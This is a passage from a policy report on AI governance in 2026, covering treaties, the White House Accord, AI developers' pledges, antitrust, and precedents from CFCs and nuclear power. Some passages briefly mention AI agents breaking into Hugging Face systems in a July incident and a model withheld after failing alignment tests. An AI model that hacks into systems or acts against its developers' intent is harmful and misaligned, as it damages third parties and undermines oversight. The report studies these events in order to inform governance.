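By this reasoning, Trump could win Senate support for limits on AI with fewer concessions than a president known for worrying about AI. A more cautious successor might have to offer something in return, such as faster permits for data centres or more money for military AI, which would partly offset the limits.

Presidents can also avoid the Senate's treaty vote by making an executive agreement, as they do for most American international commitments. Obama accepted the Paris climate agreement and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran this way, and Trump left both. The AI arrangements that the United States and China made in 2026 also rest on the president's authority alone. Avoiding the vote widens the range of deals the United States can accept at the time of signing, but leaves the next president free to drop them. Executive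 agreements also work only for commitments that the president can carry out without Congress. A president can tell officials to pass on incident reports, but would probably need a law to cap the size of private companies' training runs, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

Senate approval of a treaty does not stop a later president from leaving it. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, although the Senate had approved both. CENJOWS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, counts the end of these two treaties among the main steps in dismantling American and Russian arms control.

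### How political upheaval can lead to agreement

Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that changes of leader can make agreements possible, although these exits suggest that they are mostly bad for agreements. She studies domestic political volatility, meaning changes in a state's politics that raise the possibility of a change in its foreign policy, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest. Volatility makes rivals less sure of what they believed before, even if they don't know whether the new leader is better than the last one.

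In an invented example, a state gains 4 from mutual restraint if its rival is honest and loses 6 if the rival cheats. Light monitoring reduces the gain to 3.5, because monitoring is itself a burden, and the loss to 2.5. Intensive monitoring reduces the gain to 2.5 and the loss to 0.5. No restraint is worth 0.

| Chance that the rival is honest | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | Best choice |
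|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 | Informal restraint |
| 70% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | Lightly monitored agreement |
| 30% | −3.0 | −0.7 | 0.4 | Intensively monitored agreement |
| 10% | −5.0 | −1.9 | −0.2 | No restraint |

Political upheaval in a rival state can make an agreement worthwhile in two ways, which Vaynman calls hedging and risking. In hedging, a state that is 90% sure its rival is honest doesn't need a written agreement, but if upheaval cuts that confidence to 70%, a lightly monitored agreement becomes worth having. In risking, a state that gives its rival only a 10% chance of being honest wants no deal, but if upheaval raises that chance to 30%, a closely monitored deal becomes worth trying.

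Vaynman has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. In her dissertation, which used data from 1816 to 2007, leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes (Vaynman, 2014). Their effect on monitoring depended on how the two states had got along before.

Her main case is the 1987 INF treaty. At a meeting with Reagan that September, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Neither side trusted the other, and the treaty they signed in December had intrusive inspections, as the risking path predicts. Vaynman also examines the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, the 2015 Iran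 deal, and the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel, which followed food riots in Egypt and a change of government in Israel.

On the hedging path, a new agreement is a sign that trust has fallen, and it may do little more than formalize what both states were already doing. Someone counting signed agreements would still record it as progress. Agreements that result from upheaval may also be fragile. India and Pakistan, for example, were fighting in Kargil within three months of signing the Lahore Declaration.

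Vaynman's statistics cover whether rivals sign agreements, while the pessimistic view is about whether agreements last, so both can be right. Hassan Rouhani's election in 2013 helped make the Iran nuclear deal possible, and Donald Trump's election in 2016 led to US withdrawal from it. If political volatility speeds up both signing and leaving, a country that changes government often would sign many agreements, few of which would last.

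### American policy after January 2025

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three weeks later, Vice President J.D. Vance spoke at the Paris summit, where the United States refused to sign the declaration. According to Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Vance aimed to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

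The Trump administration published an AI Action Plan in July 2025. Trump signed three orders to begin carrying it out. They barred the government from buying ideologically biased models, sped up data centre construction and promoted exports of American AI (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*). In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that it would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*.

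This is good evidence that a new leader can quickly reverse a country's position. But the summit declarations had required little of the United States, so there was little for Trump to undo. Although the change of leader hurt the multilateral agreements, Trump went further with China than Biden had. Biden's officials held one formal meeting with China on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, while Trump's agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

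Vaynman's theory explains the bilateral agreements only loosely, partly because they came well over a year after the change of president. Under the theory, the two governments should also have insisted on close monitoring if they expected each other to cheat, but the 2026 arrangements include none. Perhaps neither government sees much to gain from breaking a promise to warn the other about a runaway agent.

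American policy also shifted without a change of leader. Trump used to dismiss fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax", but in late September 2026 he endorsed outside safety audits of AI companies. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, connects the shift to the November elections and to voters' scepticism about AI.

### Why worried voters may not get a treaty

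In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. Eastland reported that more than seven in ten voters told Quinnipiac they preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails.

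Trump and the heads of the main AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord with no legal force. A week earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

Polls like these measure how many people hold a view but give little indication of how many would change their vote over it. Suppose 70% of voters want strict limits on AI and 5% of them vote mainly on that issue, while 15% of the other 30% vote mainly on opposing limits. A candidate could then lose 3.5% of the electorate by rejecting limits and 4.5% by supporting them. Public support for arms control has often been broad but weak in this way. Kreps and colleagues note that a Pew survey in December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, found majority support for the treaty, but 83% of Americans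 had heard little or nothing about it.

Someone who wants stricter guardrails may also be thinking of American law rather than a treaty with China. Much of the anger is local. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes bipartisan grassroots opposition to data centres. Towns can fight data centres, and Congress can respond to public anger, without an international agreement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill, although Common Dreams reports that a Republican congressman later proposed a temporary ban.

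The White House accord gave Trump another way to respond to voters without a new law. Its text allows that its steps might later become law, so it could be a first stage. But if it satisfies enough people, it will reduce the pressure for anything stronger. Greater public attention could also make a treaty harder to pass. Putnam points out that such attention often brings in groups that would lose little if the talks failed.

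### Why DuPont changed its position

Companies usually care more about a regulation than voters do, because it affects them more. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, spent years opposing limits on them. In September 1986, a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, an alliance of American CFC makers and users accepted international limits on the growth of production. DuPont then said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to buy them.

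One explanation is that DuPont expected to profit. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that CFCs had become a cheap commodity, so a company with good laboratories could earn more from patented replacements. Customers would pay for those only if the law took away the cheaper product. But DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s and had nothing ready to sell in 1986. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, found that most of the progress on substitutes came after governments decided to regulate.

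The threat of American regulation may also explain why American companies favored a treaty on CFCs. An environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1984, and the settlement set a deadline for the agency to decide on further limits. The 1978 American ban on CFC sprays had not restricted most foreign producers, and the companies didn't want that to happen again. A treaty would also bind their European competitors. The threat of regulation is a better explanation than the hope of profit for why companies without a finished substitute would prefer a treaty.

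Scientific evidence is the strongest explanation for DuPont's second change, its promise in March 1988 to stop making CFCs. On 4 March its chairman was still telling three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. The company reversed its position on 24 March, nine days after the expert panel reported ozone loss in the north. The protocol already required production to fall by about half, so giving up the rest cost DuPont less than it would have two years earlier.

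### What AI developers ask for

At the Security Council on 23 September 2026, the heads of two leading AI developers asked for international rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification and international reports of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

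Amodei also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as it needed to make each new system safe. Yoshua Bengio replied that governments shouldn't accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, because the race was "the product of choices", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He is partly right, since each company can choose to slow down, but in a trust dilemma one company's restraint doesn't end the race unless the others follow.

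ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Kratsios, who rejected centralised control at the same meeting, said worries about AI were no reason to pause it. He argued that nobody can govern a technology they don't understand, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. That objection is reasonable against detailed rules written too early, but less reasonable against Amodei's request for common tests, which would help governments understand the technology. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques and promoted open-source models.

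The meeting resembled the 1978 Bonn summit in that powerful Americans were asking for the policy that many foreign governments wanted. But the Americans who used foreign pressure at Bonn were senior officials with a say in the decision, whereas Altman and Amodei can only lobby the president.

Companies may also support rules in general while resisting particular ones. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world calling for regulation. In August 2025 a new political fund started with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

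Anthropic's proposals have varied in strength. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Editorji's *AI risks are here, time for tough rules* reported that the company would also publish a legislative proposal on testing, and that Amodei wanted outside tests to be mandatory for models above a computing threshold.

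In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

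A court test would protect companies from a government that wanted to punish them for political reasons. But prosecutors would struggle to prove that a catastrophe was imminent before anyone had used the model. The draft is weak evidence of what Anthropic would accept in a treaty, because it is one bill from one company and lobbyists often start with a text they think can pass.

Safety rules can also hurt competitors. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to protect its business from cheaper rivals. People suspected DuPont of similar motives. A rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public, but other governments will be slower to believe the company's warnings, especially if the models it wants to restrict are mostly Chinese.

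### What could replace CFC substitutes

AI developers have more to lose from limits than DuPont did. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the chemicals that replaced them did the same jobs. Frontier models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a model that stays below a limit would do less than one that exceeds it. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they could afford limits more easily, yet neither signed the Paris Call in November 2026.

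Developers might instead profit from a limit by spending less. Suppose a developer in a race earns 10 and spends 8 on chips and research, for a profit of 2. Under a common limit, it earns 7 and spends 3, for a profit of 4. If it holds back alone, it earns 3 and spends 3, for no profit. It would have good reason to want a limit on everyone. But if a developer could break the limit, spend 8 and earn 14, its profit would be 6, so each developer would be tempted to cheat and the limit would need enforcement. Investors who paid for the prospect of far more capable AI might also prefer the race to a safe profit.

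The threat of one-sided regulation has so far pushed companies towards Congress rather than a treaty. California and New York passed safety laws for frontier developers in 2025, and much of the industry responded by asking for a single national law to override state rules. Strict federal limits that left Chinese developers free would give American companies the same reason DuPont had to want an international agreement. But the companies would also have a strong argument against those limits, because Washington fears losing to China far more than it feared losing refrigerant sales to Europe.

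Chip makers like Nvidia would lose sales if developers trained fewer large models. But an agreement that relied on chips with built-in security features could require data centres to replace the chips they already have. The makers would then be in the same position as DuPont with its CFC substitutes, selling a product that few customers would pay extra for until the law required it.

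## How AI developers differ from states as parties

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide what many of the most capable AI systems can do and when the public gets them, but none of these companies can join a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers agreements between states, and a 1986 convention covers those that involve international organisations. An agreement between a government and a company is only a contract. After Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951, Britain argued that the company's oil concession was also a treaty between the two countries, but the International Court of Justice rejected that argument.

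A developer takes on safety duties through national law, a contract or its own public pledge. Some contracts already exist. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements that let its testing centre evaluate developers' models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Companies come closest to joining a treaty regime in deep-sea mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the international seabed must sign a contract with the International Seabed Authority and find a member state to sponsor it. An international AI agency could require a similar contract for access to chips. But in April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries held seabed contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, sought permission to mine from the United States, which had never joined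 the convention. An AI developer could similarly turn to a country that had plenty of chips and stayed outside the agreement.

### From treaty text to training run

A treaty might require each state to ensure that no developer starts a training run above 10^26 operations until an independent evaluator has approved its safeguards. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a similar duty requires a state to pass suitable laws and supervise its companies carefully. A state that has done so isn't liable if a company breaks the rules anyway. A forbidden training run could therefore take place without any state having violated the treaty.

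A state may also need to pass a law to carry out a treaty. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes such a law. This can be slow. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, Congress passed the necessary law in October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued its rules for companies at the end of December 1999, 32 months after ratification. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5 29 months after GPT-4.

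A regulator then has to define a training run. A developer could spend 6 × 10^25 operations on initial training and another 6 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and call them separate runs. Each would be under the limit, although training the model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total.

Someone at the company has to predict how much compute a training run will use and tell the regulator in time. The EU's AI Act gives a developer up to two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will pass the Act's threshold, and training may be well under way by then. The developer could also train the model in a rented data centre in a country outside the treaty, unless its home country's law covers what companies do abroad.

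If the rule works only when the state's supervision, the law, the definition, the company's report and the law's reach abroad all hold, and each has an independent 90% chance of holding, the rule will work only 59% of the time, even if everyone acts in good faith.

### What governments can force companies to do

A determined government can act much faster. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order stating that it created no licensing requirement for AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks after that, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*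 argues that these actions amount to licensing without a law behind it.

The clearest difference between developers and states is that governments can compel developers. The United States could not have imposed these measures on China. This power makes an agreement easier to enforce once the right governments have signed. But the measures controlled who could use finished models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 95% of the agents in the July break-in at Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI research model, so a rule about public releases would not have covered most of them.

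Chesterman argues that states and AI companies hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use them for a common purpose. States control markets, infrastructure and strategic supplies such as chips. Companies decide what to build, how quickly, with which safeguards, and when to release it. He cites the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. Governments committed to bringing their digital laws into line with international law by 2030, but they only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

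The events of June 2026 suggest that Chesterman's balance depends heavily on which state is involved. The government of the country where a developer is based can compel it, not just call on it, at least for a while. Most other governments can restrict sales in their own markets but have no direct control over the laboratory.

Companies also hold most of the technical information. During the missile talks that began in 1969, a Soviet general asked the Americans not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues, but the Soviet government as a whole still had that information. An American negotiator on AI might have to ask OpenAI, whose managers have good commercial reasons not to tell the whole story. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes the American testing institute as a minor participant in these debates and Britain's as far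 larger and more powerful.

### Short lives and impatient investors

Countries rarely disappear, and when they do, other countries usually take over their treaties. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed a protocol in 1992 that made them all parties to the START I nuclear treaty. AI companies have no comparable practice for voluntary pledges. Inflection was one of the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments of 2023. Eight months later, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff. The pledge stayed with Inflection, which had lost the people who could have kept it and turned to selling AI tools to businesses.

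A company can change its policy within a day. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea the same day. Governments would have needed months to agree on a similar statement. But a company can drop a policy just as fast, whereas a state that wants to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the UN Security Council.

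Investors limit how long a developer can pause development. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025, on revenue of $4.6 billion. He argues that shifting money from capability to safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much as one spent on capability. A company that loses money has to persuade investors that later profits will be worth the wait, and a long pause makes that harder.

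Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could make safety decisions with confidence. This suggests he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder, though OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who presumably want a return too.

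### Competition law

AI developers that agree to improve their products more slowly might violate antitrust law, a risk governments don't face when they agree to build fewer missiles. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

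Unlike that agreement, which made the air dirtier, an AI slowdown would be meant to protect the public, but that purpose may not be a defence. An American engineering society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978 and held that a court can't excuse a restraint on the ground that competition itself is dangerous.

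On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. Their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a waiver from competition law. Altman then said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat these remarks as proof that the companies made an agreement and knew it might be illegal. They still have to persuade a court that similar public statements amount to an agreement.

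AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called the request "moat-digging" and suspects that an exemption would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that other current and former officials think existing law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. A 2014 policy on cyber security supports that view for sharing technical warnings about threats, but it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and hadn't replaced them by July 2026, according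 to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

Developers can probably warn each other about a new kind of attack, but they would take a serious antitrust risk by agreeing on when to train their next models. A government could remove that risk by imposing the limit itself, since a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its rivals. American law also protects competitors who lobby together, so developers may jointly ask Congress for a limit they could not safely adopt among themselves. This gives companies that want a slowdown a practical reason to prefer law to a private pact.

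### What companies did with earlier pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether companies keep their pledges. Starting in July 2023, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang and colleagues turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for answers. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that the answer was yes.

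The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17% there, or 8 of 48 possible points, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company with good security might sensibly keep the details private. Some of the companies that scored zero for security hardly develop models. The scores also can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, because a company may have been testing its models before it made any promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would count as fulfilling them, and that companies report what they changed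 as a result.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to set the level at which risks would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. By March 2025 the evaluation group METR had counted 12 published frameworks from the 20 signatories. None came from the three Chinese companies that had signed. Musk's xAI published a draft in February and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

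No official body decides whether a company has broken the Seoul commitments. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its safety information only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments, Google said it was keeping them, and the dispute went no further.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among more than two dozen early signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and no major Chinese developer was on the early list. The Act still applies to Meta if it offers its models in Europe, and since August 2026 the European Commission has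 been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, weren't among the signatories. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes much of the one-page text, which describes four layers of controls and audits:

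- Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

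Companies could do a lot of good by following this plan, but their promise to follow it is weak. Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies, points out that the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. He writes that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise. The word "will" appears only where the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards. The text is a little firmer at the end, where it describes the companies as "committed to doing this".

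Aalok Mehta, a former Google policy official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the FTC can act against a company that breaks a public promise, because the promise may have deceived customers. The FTC would still have to show what the company had promised. A company with no outside auditor would be an easy case, but one with weak internal controls could argue that they were "robust", a word the accord doesn't define.

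Mehta also thinks the companies have their own reasons to comply, since distrust of AI drives away customers and many of their staff worry about the technology. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. Sanger thinks the framework goes beyond the 2023 commitments in one respect, by including outside experts in the development process, where they can raise the alarm.

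Critics of the accord mostly object to who makes the decisions. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord has no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a company could hire an undemanding evaluator. In Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor in Sydney, complains that the text sets no consequences for breaking it. The same article also cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who noticed that the accord doesn't mention slowing down, although several of its signatories had called for that two weeks earlier.

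According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known pledges wouldn't be enough and so followed them with an executive order. Trump revoked that order and has so far done nothing comparable to back his own accord. Amodei called the accord "a start", which seems about right only if a law follows.

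### Two older industries

Two American industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters, with very different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required every member to accept its codes on pollution and safety. At first the association relied on members' own reports, sent no outside inspectors and was reluctant to expel anyone.

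Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members did. Without penalties, the programme seems to have attracted companies that wanted its good reputation more than its obligations.

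Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later confirmed part of this. They found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants outside the programme, but that membership cut accidents by roughly two thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. By the same reasoning, AI developers should be quite good at keeping promises to protect their models from theft, and less good at keeping promises to prevent those models from harming outsiders. The low security scores in the White House study don't fit this very well, unless the companies were doing more than they disclosed.

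The nuclear industry did better. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives see how their plants compare at a private annual meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. The government also tightened its rules after the accident, so the drop can't be attributed to INPO alone.

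Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe assessment of the company's management, and its top two executives left. Joseph Rees, who tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that INPO's influence depended on the regulator's backing.

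| Scheme | Who checks | What failure can cost | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, in its first decade | The company | Very little | For pollution law, but not for the codes |
| INPO | Visiting teams from INPO and other operators | Standing among peers, higher insurance costs | Can shut a plant |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody | Bad publicity | None for these promises |
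| EU code of practice, 2025 | The European Commission | Fines under the AI Act | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
| White House Accord, 2026 | An evaluator the company chooses | Bad publicity, perhaps an FTC case | None dedicated to frontier safety |

Rees's title refers to the nuclear operators' shared reputation. After Three Mile Island, each believed that one more accident anywhere could close every plant in the country. Anthropic's head tries to create the same feeling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), writing that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. But nuclear operators in the 1980s were mostly local monopolies whose customers couldn't switch, so they lost nothing by helping a plant in another state. A business that loses faith in OpenAI can move to Google the same day, so an accident at one developer may help its rivals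 as long as the public doesn't turn against all of them.

INPO also complicates the recommendation that companies publish evidence of what they have done. Operators spoke frankly to its inspectors partly because its reports stayed private. This secrecy was tolerable because a public regulator also inspected the plants and could close them. AI developers have asked for similar confidentiality but have no such regulator. Until they have one, most outsiders can check on them only through what they publish.

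### One company holding back alone

A company that slows down on its own avoids competition law, and OpenAI did so several times in 2026. After the July break-in, it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *path to astra*, and it didn't restart a large training run until 28 August. In early August, it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, so it expanded testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In late September, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

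This was real restraint, because the model was nearly ready to sell, but it lasted only until mid-November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked that model second in the world. The episode shows that a developer can reject a particular model when it expects a better one soon. Giving up a whole generation of models while rivals carry on would be much harder.

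Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. If rivals release a new generation every six months and one company takes six weeks longer on each of its own, it will be almost a full generation behind after four generations.

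*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a reason to think restraint can spread anyway, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in those practices. He believes customers and the press can have a similar effect.

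In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company at the front draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes part of this, admitting that his method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The method probably works well for practices where a company gives up little compared with the value of a good engineer, such as publishing research or admitting outside evaluators, but a company would lose far more from a long delay than a few recruits are worth.

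In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. *Time* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise, partly because it saw little use in stopping while competitors raced ahead.

Anthropic's current rules roughly indicate how much restraint it thinks it can sustain alone. It waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he thinks only a law can ensure that everyone complies, but Congress had passed none in the eleven weeks since his first essay.

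## How agreements deepen, hollow out or end

The 1985 Vienna ozone convention put no limit on any chemical, yet by 1996 industrial countries had almost stopped making CFCs. Supporters of the non-binding AI declarations hope that these weak texts will also bring governments together and lead to stronger ones. Some agreements have grown stronger this way, but many others have stayed weak, lost their effect or ended.

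### From a framework to limits

The Vienna convention is a framework treaty. It sets a shared aim and regular meetings but leaves the limits to later treaties, called protocols, which each member can join or refuse. Governments can therefore sign it before they know what the limits will cost. The Montreal Protocol followed two and a half years later.

The protocol's members have been able to tighten it quickly because an unusual rule lets them speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers without new ratifications. They seek consensus first, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes most of the developing members and most of the industrial ones. The decision binds every member about six months after official notice, even those that voted against it. In practice members have always reached consensus, but a government that holds out knows it could be outvoted.

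In 1990 they used this rule to turn the promised halving of CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996. Covering a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In October 2016 members agreed to cut HFCs, greenhouse gases that had replaced many of the older chemicals. The United States ratified that amendment six years later.

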